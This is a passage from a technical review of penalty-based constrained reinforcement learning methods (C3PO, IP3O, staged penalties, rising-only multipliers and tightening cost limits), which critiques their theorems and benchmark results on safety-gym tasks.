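C3PO kept to the limit on six of the eight tasks. On five of those, its cost ended 10 or more below the limit, further than the noise estimate suggests, so the margin didn't vanish in practice. On CarButton and PointGoal its cost ended well over the limit, so its high returns there don't count as safe. The table from Milosevic and colleagues only partly supports their conclusion that C3PO consistently gets higher returns than earlier PPO penalty methods and keeps more strictly to the limit. P3O had the higher return on Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, and the lower cost on CarButton, PointGoal and PointPush. Belouadah and colleagues later re-ran P3O, EPO, IPO and C-TRPO, and the ranking changed from task to task.

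The evidence that C3PO trains more steadily is weaker. In the learning curves, C3PO approaches the limit from below while Lagrangian methods oscillate around it, but the caption to the fuller set of curves describes them as hand-picked examples. Milosevic and colleagues also raised κ on a linear schedule, so either that schedule or the receding threshold could have steadied the runs.

The table below gives the slope of each penalty in this section. The slope is the weight the penalty puts on cost. The variable m is the margin inside the limit and x is the violation beyond it, both in the units each method uses.

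| Penalty | Just inside the limit | At the limit | Beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0 | 0 | κx |
| P3O | 0 | jumps from 0 to κ | κ |
| EPO with softplus | a little under κ/2 | κ/2 | rises past κ as x grows |
| IPO | 1/(tm) | infinite | no value |
| Proactive CPO | 1/(τm), at most τ | τ | τ |
| C3PO | 0, or κ if the update uses more than a share w of the margin | jumps from 0 to κ | κ |

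## Rewarding the margin inside the limit with IP3O

P3O puts no weight on cost until the cost exceeds the limit, and then adds the full weight at once. IPO's logarithmic barrier takes effect earlier, but it is undefined once the cost reaches the limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) introduces Incrementally Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (IP3O), which is designed to avoid both problems. IP3O gives the policy a small bonus for staying below the limit. The bonus shrinks as the cost approaches the limit and turns into a penalty beyond it.

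The IP3O paper illustrates the idea with a robot that has to reach a rock on the far side of a pond. The robot is most likely to fall in if it takes the shortest path. A bonus for low cost keeps it further from the water, but too large a bonus keeps it so far away that it never reaches the rock.

### Why the bonus has to level off

P3O's penalty, max(0, x), has the same shape as the ReLU function used in neural networks. A simple way to add a bonus is to use the leaky ReLU, which equals x above zero and sx below it, where s is a small positive number. Hazra and colleagues reject it because its slope stays at s below zero, so a policy already far inside the limit still gains by reducing its cost further, and this gain may outweigh the reward.

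A leaky ReLU acts as a fixed multiplier of κs inside the limit. Suppose κ = 20, s = 0.1 and λ* = 1. Near the limit, reducing the cost by 1 loses about 1 unit of return and gains 2 units of bonus, so the policy keeps lowering its cost. In the one-variable model with b = 0.02, the loss and gain balance only when the cost is 50 below the limit. With a limit of 25, the cost can't fall that far, so the robot ends up avoiding all cost and may never set off. With s = 0.01, the weight inside the limit is only 0.2, which is too weak to create a margin, and the kink at the limit is almost as sharp as P3O's.

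The exponential linear unit (ELU) levels off. Below zero it equals α(exp(x) − 1), which approaches −α, so a policy far inside the limit gains almost nothing from more caution. But its slope just below the limit is α, while the slope above is 1. With α = 0.1, the weight on cost would jump tenfold at the limit. Hazra and colleagues therefore chose a variant without the jump, the continuously differentiable ELU:

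CELU(x) = x for x ≥ 0, and α(exp(x/α) − 1) for x < 0.

Its slope inside the limit is exp(x/α), which rises smoothly to 1. With κ = 20 and α = 1, the weight on cost is 0.13 at 5 below the limit, 1.0 at 3 below, 7.4 at 1 below and 20 at the limit. It stays at 20 for any violation, as in P3O. So the "incremental" part of the penalty lies entirely inside the limit, and a violation of 50 gets the same weight as a violation of 1.

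P3O penalises the policy only after a violation, but IPO's barrier rises throughout the safe region, and the softplus version of EPO also starts penalising before a violation. Hazra and colleagues write that all three methods penalise only after a violation, which is wrong for IPO and for that version of EPO. OmniSafe's IPO code replaces negative penalty weights with a fixed maximum, which also caps the weight just inside the limit.

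As cost drops further below the limit, the weight that IP3O's CELU penalty puts on it shrinks faster than a logarithmic barrier's. If both penalties are set so that the policy settles 3 below the limit when λ* = 1, then at 10 below the limit the barrier still puts a weight of 0.3 on cost, while CELU puts about 0.001. With CELU, a policy that is still learning its task far below the limit can therefore learn almost entirely from reward.

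### One pass through the algorithm

IP3O minimises the loss

L = L_R + κ·CELU(L_C).

L_R is the average of −w·A_R, where w is PPO's probability ratio and A_R the reward advantage. L_C is the predicted violation of the new policy:

L_C = (J_C − d) + (average of w·A_C)/(1 − γ).

Both averages use clipped ratios. Dividing by 1 − γ converts an average cost advantage per step into a change in total cost. With γ = 0.99, an average of 0.05 becomes a predicted rise of 5. If there are several limits, the loss adds up a separate CELU term for each.

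The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. As in PPO-Lagrangian, run the current policy for a batch of episodes, measure J_C and compute the reward and cost advantages. Then update the two critics.
2. Calculate L_R and L_C for the current version of the new policy, apply CELU to L_C, and take a gradient step that lowers L.
3. Repeat step 2 for several passes over the batch. The pseudocode stops early if the KL divergence leaves an allowed range, but in their experiments Hazra and colleagues relied on PPO's clipping instead.
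4. Make the new policy the current one.

The printed description of IP3O contains two slips that an implementation needs to correct. The pseudocode adds the gradient of the loss to the policy, but minimising the loss requires subtracting the gradient. The formula for L_R also clips the ratio before multiplying it by the advantage, whereas PPO takes the minimum after multiplying. When the advantage is negative, the printed version puts no limit on how far an update can reduce the action's probability.

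### Where the cost settles

The cost stops rising where the penalty pulls as hard as the reward:

κ·exp(x/α) = λ*.

The policy therefore settles α·ln(κ/λ*) below the limit. Hazra and colleagues used κ = 20 throughout but a different α for each benchmark suite. For λ* = 1 the margins are:

| α | Benchmark suite | Margin if the loss weighs reward and cost on the same scale | Margin with the printed loss and γ = 0.99 |
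|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Safety-Gymnasium navigation | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | Speed limits | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 1.0 | Bullet Safety Gym | 3.0 | 7.6 |

The last two columns differ because the printed loss, like IPO's, measures reward per step and cost per episode. A λ* of 1 then counts as 0.01, and the logarithm changes from ln 20 to ln 2,000. OmniSafe's P3O code omits the factor 1/(1 − γ) from the predicted violation. Hazra and colleagues adapted their baselines from OmniSafe, and if they built IP3O by changing that P3O code, the smaller margins apply.

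The IP3O paper doesn't mention any rescaling of costs, which would matter just as much. If a program divides costs by 10 before applying CELU, α = 0.1 corresponds to a full unit of cost and all the margins grow tenfold. The code is public, so both can be checked there before copying the paper's α.

The logarithm makes the margin insensitive to κ. Doubling κ adds only 0.69α, so a cautious κ costs little. (If λ* is larger than κ, the penalty never balances the reward inside the limit, and the policy exceeds it as it would under P3O.)

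The margin lowers the return by about λ* times its width. On PointGoal1, where the runs by Spoor and colleagues gave a slope of a little over 1 and a return of about 24 near the limit, a margin of 0.3 would lower the return by roughly 1%, and a margin of 3 would lower it by about 13%. With the printed loss, the return would fall by roughly 3% for α = 0.1 and 30% for α = 1.0.

Staying below the limit sacrifices less return on the speed-limit tasks. For Ant, OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* lists a return of 5,978 at a cost of 958 for unconstrained PPO and 3,262 at a cost of 12 for PPO-Lagrangian, an average difference of about 3 units of return per unit of cost. At that rate, IP3O with α = 0.5 would settle 1 to 3 units of cost below the limit and lose 3 to 10 units of return, at most 0.3% of the total. The slope near the limit is probably steeper than this average, but the loss should still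 be small.

### How wide the curve must be

Smoothing the kink helps only if the smooth part is wide compared with the steps the cost takes. Suppose each batch fixes the penalty's pull for one whole update. In the one-variable model without the bend, the cost then moves by

x_new = x + a(λ* − κφ′(x)).

At the settling point, the pull changes by λ*/α for each unit of cost, so each update multiplies a small deviation by 1 − aλ*/α. Here aλ* is how much the reward alone would raise the cost in one update. If α is larger than aλ*, deviations shrink steadily. If α is between aλ*/2 and aλ*, they change sign at each update but still shrink. If α is smaller than aλ*/2, they grow.

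With a = 1 and λ* = 1, the reward raises the cost by 1 per update. At α = 1.0, the cost settles almost at once. At α = 0.5, the update is on the boundary of stability, so small deviations hardly shrink. At α = 0.1, each deviation is nine times as large as the last until the cost crosses the limit. After that, the cost can drop by as much as 19 in a single update and take about 19 updates to climb back, as it would under P3O with the same κ.

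The printed loss instead recalculates L_C at every gradient step, so the pull can fade partway through an update, before the cost has fallen too far. The width needed therefore depends on how much the reward raises the cost in one gradient step. Hazra and colleagues used minibatches of 64 steps, so one pass over 5,000 steps makes about 78 gradient steps. If the reward raises the cost by 1 over the pass, each gradient step raises it by about 0.013, and even α = 0.1 is more than wide enough. But P3O recalculates its penalty in the same way, so its sawtooth would be only about 0.25 high, leaving little oscillation for a smoother penalty to remove.

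In OmniSafe's P3O code, the recalculation has almost no effect because the code omits the factor 1/(1 − γ). A predicted fall of 5 in cost changes the penalty's input by only 0.05, so the penalty stays on or off for nearly the whole update, as in the one-step model. A smoother penalty could help most in this situation, if α is large enough.

Noise narrows the difference between IP3O and P3O further. A batch of 5,000 steps holds five 1,000-step episodes, so with the standard deviation of 30 assumed earlier for single episodes, the batch average has a standard error of about 13. CELU's slope rises from 5% to 100% of its maximum within the last 3α below the limit, a band 0.3 units of cost wide with α = 0.1 and 3 units wide with α = 1.0. At most about 1% of batches would land in the narrower band and 9% in the wider one. For all other batches, IP3O's pull is nearly the same as P3O's.

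Noise also makes P3O settle below the limit. With κ = 20 and the smaller standard error of 5.5, it settles 9.0 below. Under the same conditions, IP3O settles 9.2 below with α = 0.1, 9.6 below with α = 0.5 and 10.2 below with α = 1.0. Most of IP3O's margin here therefore comes from measurement error and a large κ, and very little comes from the bonus.

A wider curve with a smaller κ might work better. With κ = 2 and α = 5, the noise-free margin is 3.5, and the curvature at the settling point is 0.2, close to the K_P of 0.18 that damped the multiplier well. But κ must then be within about a factor of two of λ*, whereas κ = 20 allows a much worse guess.

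### What the two theorems establish

Hazra and colleagues state in their first theorem that the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions if κ is at least λ*. The theorem can't hold for a penalty that settles below the limit whenever κ is larger than λ*.

The proof requires κ·CELU(x) to be at least λ*x for every x, but this inequality can fail when x is negative. For example, if x = −0.01, α = 0.5, κ = 20 and λ* = 1, then κ·CELU(x) is about −0.198, while λ*x is −0.01. With the same α, κ and λ*, the inequality fails for every policy whose cost is between the limit and about 10 below it. The proof's justification is that CELU never falls below −α, which is true but doesn't imply the inequality.

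The earlier example with policies A and B, where λ* is 0.2, is a counterexample. With κ = 0.3 and α = 1, the half-and-half mixture, which is the best policy within the limit, scores 7.00 on the penalised objective. A mixture with a cost of 24.6 has a return of only 6.92, but its bonus raises its score to 7.02. Maximising the penalised objective therefore does not select the best policy within the limit, though the mixture it selects is close to the best one.

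The theorem does hold if κ equals λ* exactly, since CELU then lies on or above the line λ*x/κ everywhere, but setting κ this way requires knowing λ* in advance. Hazra and colleagues concede in their appendix that the penalty limits the achievable reward because the policy keeps responding to cost inside the limit. This contradicts the theorem and agrees with the settling-point calculation.

Their second theorem bounds the error of minimising the IP3O loss instead of solving the original problem. For one constraint the bound is

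√(2δ)·γε_R/(1 − γ) + κ[ √(2δ)·γε_C/(1 − γ) + |α·log h| ].

Here δ is the KL divergence between the old and new policies, and ε_R and ε_C are the largest expected reward and cost advantages of the new policy in any state. The terms containing ε_R and ε_C account for the same estimation error as P3O's bound does.

CELU's slope never quite reaches zero, so Hazra and colleagues suggest replacing the penalty with max(CELU(x), −α(1 − h)), which is flat at costs more than α·|log h| below the limit. With α = 0.5 and h = 0.05, the bonus stops growing once the cost is 1.5 below the limit. A smaller h moves this cut-off further below the limit, and the settling point doesn't change as long as h is below λ*/κ. If h is above λ*/κ, the settling point moves to the cut-off, where the penalty has a kink again because its slope jumps from zero to κh.

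They report that they didn't need the cut-off in practice. Without it, h is effectively zero and |α·log h| is infinite, so the theorem gives no finite bound for the version they trained. The bound is loose even with the cut-off. For δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99, ε_R = ε_C = 0.1, κ = 20, α = 0.5 and h = 0.05, it is about 59, while the reward part of the loss is an average advantage per step and is usually far smaller.

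The size of the bonus gives a more useful bound. No policy can earn a bonus of more than κα, so the best policy under the penalty cannot fall short of the best policy within the limit by more than κα. For the three values of α, the shortfall is at most 2, 10 and 20 in the units of the reward loss. These are units of return if the loss weighs reward and cost on the same scale. With the printed loss, they correspond to roughly 100 times as much return, so the bound does not restrict the shortfall on PointGoal1. The bound also assumes that training finds the best policy and that the cost estimates are exact.

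### How IP3O did on three benchmark suites

Hazra and colleagues compared IP3O with nine other algorithms: P3O, IPO, unconstrained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version, CPO, the projection-based PCPO, FOCOPS and CUP. FOCOPS and CUP first find an improved policy and then project it onto the policies that the network can represent or that satisfy the limit. Every run lasted 500 epochs of 5,000 steps, or 2.5 million steps, and used a cost limit of 25.

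| Suite | α | IP3O's cost | IP3O's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits (Ant, HalfCheetah, Humanoid, Swimmer) | 0.5 | within the limit | below FOCOPS and PCPO on Ant and HalfCheetah, where both exceeded the limit |
| Navigation (Goal and Button tasks) | 0.1 | frequent violations | below PCPO and IPO, which also failed to find a safe policy |
| Bullet Safety Gym (Ball and Car robots) | 1.0 | within the limit, apart from a slight excess on CarReach | slightly reduced |

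Hazra and colleagues conclude that IP3O balances safety and return better than the other methods. Its total violations are the lowest in the speed-limit and Bullet suites and slightly above the lowest in the navigation suite. They write that IP3O consistently kept to the limit better than the baselines on the navigation tasks, but they also report that its policy often broke the limit because α was low, in exchange for a much better return. The higher returns on the Goal tasks are therefore not evidence of better safe performance.

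These results appear as curves and summary plots, without a table of final returns and costs, so the size of IP3O's advantage is hard to judge. Hazra and colleagues don't state how many random seeds they used. They also don't measure how much the cost swings within a run, although steadier training is the main argument for the method. They say the baselines fail to find consistently safe policies on the Bullet tasks because of oscillation near the limit, and that IPO and P3O earn low returns on the speed-limit tasks because of a sharp change in the gradient, but they don't test either explanation in a separate experiment.

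There is also another reason to doubt the second explanation for IPO. Its low return on the speed-limit tasks might come from a barrier that starts too early. Its violations on the navigation tasks might come from OmniSafe's cap on the penalty weight, since a weight capped below λ* is too weak to keep the policy within the limit. Using the same κ and cap for all tasks could cause both problems.

IP3O was trained on HalfCheetah and Humanoid with different values of α. At α = 0.1 the return was higher, but the policy often broke the limit. At α = 0.5 it kept to the limit with a reasonable return, and larger values did not significantly improve safety. The settling-point formula correctly predicts a higher cost at α = 0.1 than at α = 0.5, but only by about 1 unit when both quantities are on the same scale. If the noise is similar to that assumed above, such a small difference is unlikely to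 turn a safe run into one with frequent violations. The one-step model suggests that α = 0.1 may instead be too narrow to prevent the sawtooth. A hidden rescaling of the costs could also explain the result.

HalfCheetah and Humanoid are also two of the tasks in the main comparison, so a reader can't tell how much IP3O gained from choosing α on tasks it was tested on. A new task needs its own search for α, or at least an estimate of λ* and of how much the cost changes per update.

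A second experiment varied the cost limit on PointGoal1 and on CarGoal1, the same task with a wheeled robot. IP3O found policies within the limit across the range Hazra and colleagues tried. This is evidence that the method can work at limits other than 25, though the experiment didn't compare IP3O with other methods at those limits.

Hazra and colleagues also extended IP3O to several vehicles at once in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. Ten cars shared an intersection or a parking lot, each acting on its own lidar readings, and the training objective added up their rewards. After 2,000 training episodes, IP3O collected about as much reward as multi-agent versions of PPO and P3O. They treated reward as the main result and didn't report a separate cost. Each test episode ended at the first crash, so the reward partly reflects safety, and the similar rewards give no evidence that IP3O drove more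 safely.

### Separating the smooth penalty from everything else

Comparing IP3O with PPO-Lagrangian can't isolate the effect of smoothing because the two methods differ in too many ways. According to OmniSafe's *Case Study*, P3O's violations already oscillate less than PPO-Lagrangian's, at a slightly lower reward. If IP3O trains more steadily than PPO-Lagrangian, the reason may be that IP3O has no multiplier.

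P3O is the closest comparison to IP3O, which differs mainly in using CELU in place of max(0, x). But OmniSafe's version of P3O doesn't clip the cost ratio and omits the factor 1/(1 − γ). If Hazra and colleagues implemented their loss as printed, IP3O puts up to 100 times as much weight on cost as OmniSafe's P3O does at the same κ. A difference between the two methods' results could then come from the scale of the penalty instead of its shape.

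OmniSafe's P3O is also a weak baseline on many of the same tasks. Its published benchmark used a limit of 25 and 10 million training steps, four times as many as Hazra and colleagues used. The entries below are average returns, with costs in brackets:

| Task | P3O | PPO-Lagrangian | PID | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,637 (21) | 3,262 (12) | 3,213 (14) | 3,184 (15) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,118 (28) | 2,946 (3) | 2,838 (8) | 2,965 (2) |
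| Humanoid | 6,342 (126) | 6,624 (6) | 6,579 (4) | 6,489 (14) |
| Swimmer | 38 (18) | 65 (28) | 91 (19) | 54 (30) |
| PointGoal1 | 1.6 (31) | 13.0 (26) | 8.4 (26) | 15.0 (34) |
| CarGoal1 | −1.1 (51) | 13.3 (22) | 10.6 (31) | 15.2 (32) |
| PointButton1 | −0.3 (53) | 4.6 (21) | 1.2 (29) | 5.9 (38) |
| CarButton1 | −2.1 (44) | 0.3 (56) | −1.4 (15) | 0.2 (32) |

P3O had a lower return than PPO-Lagrangian on all eight tasks and exceeded the limit on six. On the Goal and Button tasks, its return was close to zero or negative, so the robot made little progress, yet it still incurred a high cost. Any method that learns these tasks at all will compare well with it. P3O's costs on these tasks also varied greatly (31 ± 80 on PointGoal1, for instance), so a comparison with few runs could easily favor either method.

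P3O may perform better than these results show. In the HalfCheetah runs by Milosevic and colleagues, its return was 3,020, which is 900 higher, at nearly the same cost. Such a large gap between two runs of the same algorithm is a reason to be careful with small differences between P3O and IP3O.

FOCOPS also did much better in OmniSafe's benchmark than in the IP3O comparison by Hazra and colleagues. On Ant and HalfCheetah, it exceeded the limit in the IP3O comparison but finished well below it in OmniSafe's benchmark. OmniSafe trained for longer and used larger batches of 20,000 steps, which give a more precise estimate of the cost. Either difference may explain the better results. The IP3O results may therefore show which methods satisfy the limit early in training rather than which end up best.

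IP3O seems to have no published replication. More recent comparisons use P3O as a baseline instead, including those in *SB-TRPO* (2025), *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and work by Belouadah and colleagues. In *CRAX* (2026), a faster benchmark with ten seeds per method, PPO-Lagrangian was the only baseline to satisfy every cost limit on the two harder levels. IP3O has not been compared with a Lagrangian baseline trained for as long as the one in *CRAX*.

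A direct test would take little work. In OmniSafe's P3O code, the penalty is a single line that applies a ReLU to the predicted violation. Replacing that ReLU with CELU, while keeping κ, the clipping and the scaling the same, would change only the shape of the penalty. Running both versions from the same seeds, with CELU's α set to 0.1, 1 and 5, would also show whether the curved part of the penalty has to be wider than the steps in cost to damp the oscillation.

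## Changing the penalty or the limit as training proceeds

The methods described so far mostly keep the penalty coefficient and cost limit fixed throughout training. But a coefficient that holds a skilled robot at the limit may stop an unskilled one from learning to move. Changing the coefficient or the limit during training can avoid this, and the changes can follow a fixed timetable or respond to a measurement.

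### Raising the coefficient in stages

The classical case for raising κ during training comes from the quadratic penalty, ½κ·max(0, x)². In the one-variable model without the bend, the cost ends up above the limit by λ*/κ, so keeping the excess small requires a large κ. But starting with a large κ is risky. If the first policies have a cost of 60 and the limit is 25, κ = 1 puts a weight of 35 on cost, and the policy learns almost nothing from reward. With κ = 0.1, the weight is 3.5.

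Raising κ in stages avoids this, because each stage starts near the solution of the previous one. At that solution the weight on cost equals λ*, whatever κ is. Tripling κ therefore raises the weight to only 3λ*, and the cost then falls until the weight returns to λ*. The size of the jump depends on the ratio between successive values of κ, not on how large κ already is.

Raising κ causes the ill-conditioning that Lu and colleagues warn about. Each time κ triples, the largest stable step for the policy shrinks to about a third.

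A larger κ also amplifies measurement error. Suppose that a = 1, λ* = 1 and the standard error is 5.5, that each batch sets the pull for a whole update, and that the true cost moves little between updates. Then the stages look like this:

| κ | Where the cost settles without noise | Where it settles with noise | Typical random change in cost per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 above the limit | 9.9 above | 0.5 |
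| 0.3 | 3.3 above | 2.0 above | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 above | 3.0 below | 2.2 |
| 3 | no steady value | 6.4 below | 3.6 |

With noise, the cost reaches the limit at κ ≈ 0.46. Each stage after that lowers the return and makes the cost jitter more. In reinforcement learning, it makes more sense to stop raising κ once the average cost is at the limit than to follow the textbook advice to keep raising it, which assumes exact measurements. If the jitter is still too large, larger batches can reduce it.

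### A timetable or a measured trigger

A timetable is simple and easy to reproduce, but it doesn't respond to the cost during training. If the robot takes longer than expected to learn its task, κ may already be high before the robot earns much reward. If the robot finds a shortcut through the hazards after the last stage, κ stays the same.

A trigger changes κ only when the measured cost meets a set condition. To work well, it has to wait for the cost to settle and ignore violations that noise could explain. With κ = 0.1 in the model, a deviation shrinks by 10% per update, so 30 updates remove about 95% of it. After those updates, the average cost over ten batches has a standard error of about 1.7. A reasonable rule would be to double κ if that average is more than 3.5 above the limit. For a policy exactly on the limit, this would happen by chance about once in 50 checks.

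A trigger that responds at every update is a feedback controller, and it can bring back the oscillation seen with a learned multiplier. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use such a trigger in a method called CAP. CAP learns a model of its environment and plans with it. Because the model can be wrong, CAP adds a penalty to the predicted cost wherever the model is uncertain. Ma and colleagues argue against a fixed scale for this penalty, because too low a scale is unsafe, while too high a scale discourages exploration and can destabilise training.

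After each episode, CAP changes the scale q by

q ← max(0, q + α(J_C − d)),

where α is a learning rate. Ma and colleagues call this a proportional-integral controller, but the printed rule has only the integral part, like the ordinary multiplier. It may still avoid the slow swings, because the planner takes the new scale into account at once. Suppose the model underestimates the cost by 10, and each unit of q makes the planner leave an extra margin of 5. The violation is then 10 − 5q, and with α = 0.02 it shrinks by 10% per episode until q reaches 2. PPO needs many updates to respond to a new multiplier, and that delay is what turns accumulation into oscillation.

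Ma and colleagues report that CAP had fewer unsafe episodes than model-free methods and than versions of CAP with parts removed. CAP's scale multiplies the model's uncertainty, not the violation, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the κ of a penalty method.

### A multiplier that can only rise

One way to prevent oscillation is to let the multiplier rise but never fall. Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, where they used PPO to train a policy to control a simulated 320-megawatt nuclear reactor cooled by molten salt. The policy had to follow changing power demand while keeping two temperatures in a secondary cooling circuit within limits. Each temperature limit had its own multiplier, which started at zero, rose whenever the policy broke that limit, and otherwise stayed the same.

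They also trained policies with fixed multipliers and tested all of them on 30 episodes. The score is the reward for following demand minus the violation costs, so values closer to zero are better:

| Multiplier | Share of time in violation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, rising only | 0.15% | −252 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 37% | −1,600 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 9.2% | −746 |
| Fixed at 0.3 | 0.39% | −262 |
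| Fixed at 0.4 | 0.33% | −258 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.49% | −273 |

Learning the multipliers worked clearly better than fixing them at a poorly chosen value, but only slightly better than fixing them at a good one. The fixed value of 0.5 did worse than 0.4 on violations, which suggests that differences of this size may be partly chance, and the results don't include the spread across training runs. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of changing the multipliers during training from the effect of letting them end at different values for the two temperatures, since each fixed run lists a single value.

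Sun and colleagues write that the one-way rule avoids oscillation between safe and unsafe policies. They don't compare it with a multiplier that can also fall, so the table gives no evidence for this. The one-variable model supports the claim but also shows a drawback. With K_I = 0.01, the multiplier climbs to 1.73λ* before the cost gets back to the limit, just as an ordinary multiplier does. Because the one-way multiplier can't then come down, the cost keeps falling until the bend in the frontier stops it, 36λ* below the limit. If λ* = 1 and the limit is 25, the robot ends up incurring no cost at all.

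A multiplier that updates more slowly overshoots less. With K_I = 0.0004, it stops at 1.16λ*, and the cost settles about 8λ* below the limit. But the violations along the way add up to about 2,900λ*, compared with 173λ* at K_I = 0.01. Sun and colleagues updated their multipliers more slowly than the policy.

Noise makes the one-way rule even more cautious, because batches that exceed the limit by chance raise the multiplier λ and no batch lowers it. With a standard error of 5.5 and a true cost exactly at the limit, λ rises by about 2.2K_I per iteration on average. Letting λ decrease in small steps would be a safer choice than never lowering it.

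In the reactor study, Sun and colleagues trained on a fast approximate model and then ran a policy on the detailed simulator. When a temperature neared its limit, the policy's actions began to oscillate and destabilised other parts of the plant. The researchers suspect that the approximate model missed how sharply reactor power responds to sudden changes. A smooth training curve would not have revealed these swings, because they happen within one episode, after training has finished.

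### A looser limit at the start

A schedule can start with a generous limit and tighten it instead of raising κ. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this with a version of CPO in *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*. They argue that enforcing the full constraint from the start makes early exploration inefficient. Their method gives unsafe steps an extra allowance at first and withdraws it later, and they report better performance than the baselines at the same final limit.

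Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, use a timetable that is simple enough to add to most methods. In epoch e, the limit is

d′ = ( η − (η − 1)·min(E, e)/E )·d,

where η is the starting factor and E is the number of epochs over which the limit tightens. If d = 25, η = 2 and E = 100, the limit starts at 50 and falls by 0.25 per epoch. It is 37.5 at epoch 50 and reaches 25 at epoch 100. Zhang and Guo themselves used E = 50 with epochs of 30,000 steps, so the limit fell twice as fast and the tightening took up the first 15% of a 10-million-step run.

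The rest of their method, SMPO, multiplies each reward by a weight that depends on the episode's estimated total cost, which is the cost so far plus a critic's prediction of the cost to come. With a limit of 25 and the default settings, the weight is almost 1 when the estimate is well below the limit, 0.67 when it is 1 below, 0 at the limit and −2 when it is 1 above. SMPO therefore combines a penalty that grows steeply with the violation and a limit that changes during training. If the limit falls by 0.5 per epoch, an action with an estimated total 1 below the limit keeps two thirds of its reward, but two epochs later an action with the same total keeps none of its reward.

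(The weighting assumes that rewards are positive. If the robot gets a negative reward for moving away from its goal, a negative weight turns that into a positive one, so a robot over the limit could earn reward by retreating.)

Zhang and Guo give two reasons for starting with a loose limit. The cost critic is inaccurate at first and could penalise harmless actions, and a robot that settles into a safe region too soon may never learn the task. To test the schedule by itself, they removed only the schedule and trained with a limit of 25 throughout. On PointGoal1, the version without the schedule had a much lower return early in training. On PointGoal2, which has more hazards and obstacles, it had a significantly lower return and varied more between runs.

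This is one of the few results that isolate a schedule, but it covers two tasks with three runs each. It also concerns return, since Zhang and Guo say that removing components mainly affects reward, and they report no reduction in cost swings from the schedule. The larger variation on PointGoal2 is between runs, not within a run.

There is little reason to expect a moving limit to damp oscillation. One example is PPO-Lagrangian with the 50-epoch timetable in the one-variable model, with one iteration per epoch, K_I = 0.01 and λ* = 1 at the final limit. If the cost reaches 50 just as the timetable begins, it peaks at nearly 52 about 16 iterations later, when the limit has fallen to 42. The overshoot is 9.5, slightly more than the 8.6 with a fixed limit. A proportional gain of 0.18 reduces the overshoot to 4. The cost then runs about 1 above the falling limit, because λ must keep rising, and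 dips about 1 below it once the timetable ends.

Starting with a loose limit also makes training less safe. A policy that uses the full allowance for those 50 epochs adds 625 to the summed violation of the final limit, or 1,250 with the 100-epoch version. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but less so on a real robot.

ADRC's target path, which starts at the measured cost, avoids the sudden change in speed at the end of a linear timetable. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a budget that allows a controlled violation early in training. If both start from 50, the limits compare as follows:

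| Epoch | Linear over 100 epochs | Linear over 50 epochs | ADRC path with c_r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 47.5 | 45 | 43.4 |
| 25 | 43.8 | 37.5 | 32.2 |
| 50 | 37.5 | 25 | 26.0 |
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 25.0 |

Starting the limit at the measured cost also suits it to the first policies, which starting at twice the final value may not. The doubled limit has no effect if those policies have a cost of 30, and it still requires a sudden drop if they have a cost of 90. ADRC's ablation did isolate the effect of the path, but as described earlier, that effect varied by task.

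### Tightening when the policy is ready

The reward can also determine when to tighten the limit. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) introduces CURLTRAC, which lowers the training budget according to how well the agent performs under the current one. Its main setting is a performance threshold, and a lower threshold lets the budget shrink faster towards the target. Tests on small tasks, such as a binary tree and a grid with puddles, confirmed this effect, though the differences were smaller in the more complex grid.

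A reward trigger keeps the limit loose for as long as the agent needs to learn the task, which is the purpose of a loose start. But if the threshold is so high that the agent can't reach it without breaking the final limit, a rule that relies only on the trigger would never finish tightening. A timetable always reaches the final limit, so it would be safer to combine the two by giving each tightening step a deadline.

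*SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) tightens the constraint according to how much the policy currently violates it. The method aims for a somewhat safer policy at each step, whereas other methods try to reach the safe region at once. Each step first solves a substitute problem whose solution needn't be representable by a particular neural network, which makes it possible to guarantee that the solution moves closer to the safe region. It then trains the network to imitate that solution.

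The guarantee is a contraction, which roughly means that each step removes at least a fixed share of the remaining violation. If the share is 20%, a violation of 20 falls to 16, then 12.8, and after ten steps to 2.1. The corrections shrink as the policy approaches the limit, so it is less likely to overshoot. CSPO's fraction α has a similar purpose. However, imitation errors can keep the violation from reaching zero. If copying the solution into the network adds 1 to the violation at every step, then with the same 20% share the violation stops falling at 5.

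Mattick and colleagues prove that this class of incremental methods converges to the safe set. They report that SafeMPO is more stable, particularly early in training, when the policy has not yet learned where the limits are, and that it performs as well as or better than highly tuned baselines. SafeMPO differs from those baselines in how it finds and copies its solutions as well as in its gradual approach, so the comparison supports the method as a whole but doesn't show how much of the stability comes from taking small steps towards safety.

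### Penalty curricula for walking robots

Robotics researchers used time schedules to keep walking robots from learning to stand still, which is the easiest way to avoid penalties on things like motor torque and joint speed. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal in simulation with a curriculum that starts such penalties at a low weight and raises them over time, so the robot learns to move before it learns to move efficiently.

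With the finished policies, the real ANYmal robot reached 1.5 metres per second, 25% above its previous record, and followed speed commands more accurately than with the best existing controller while using less power. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the curriculum, because the other controller was designed by hand. The ablations of the walking policy don't isolate it either, because they changed the simulated motors. Without a learned model of how the real motors respond, the robot couldn't take a single step without falling.

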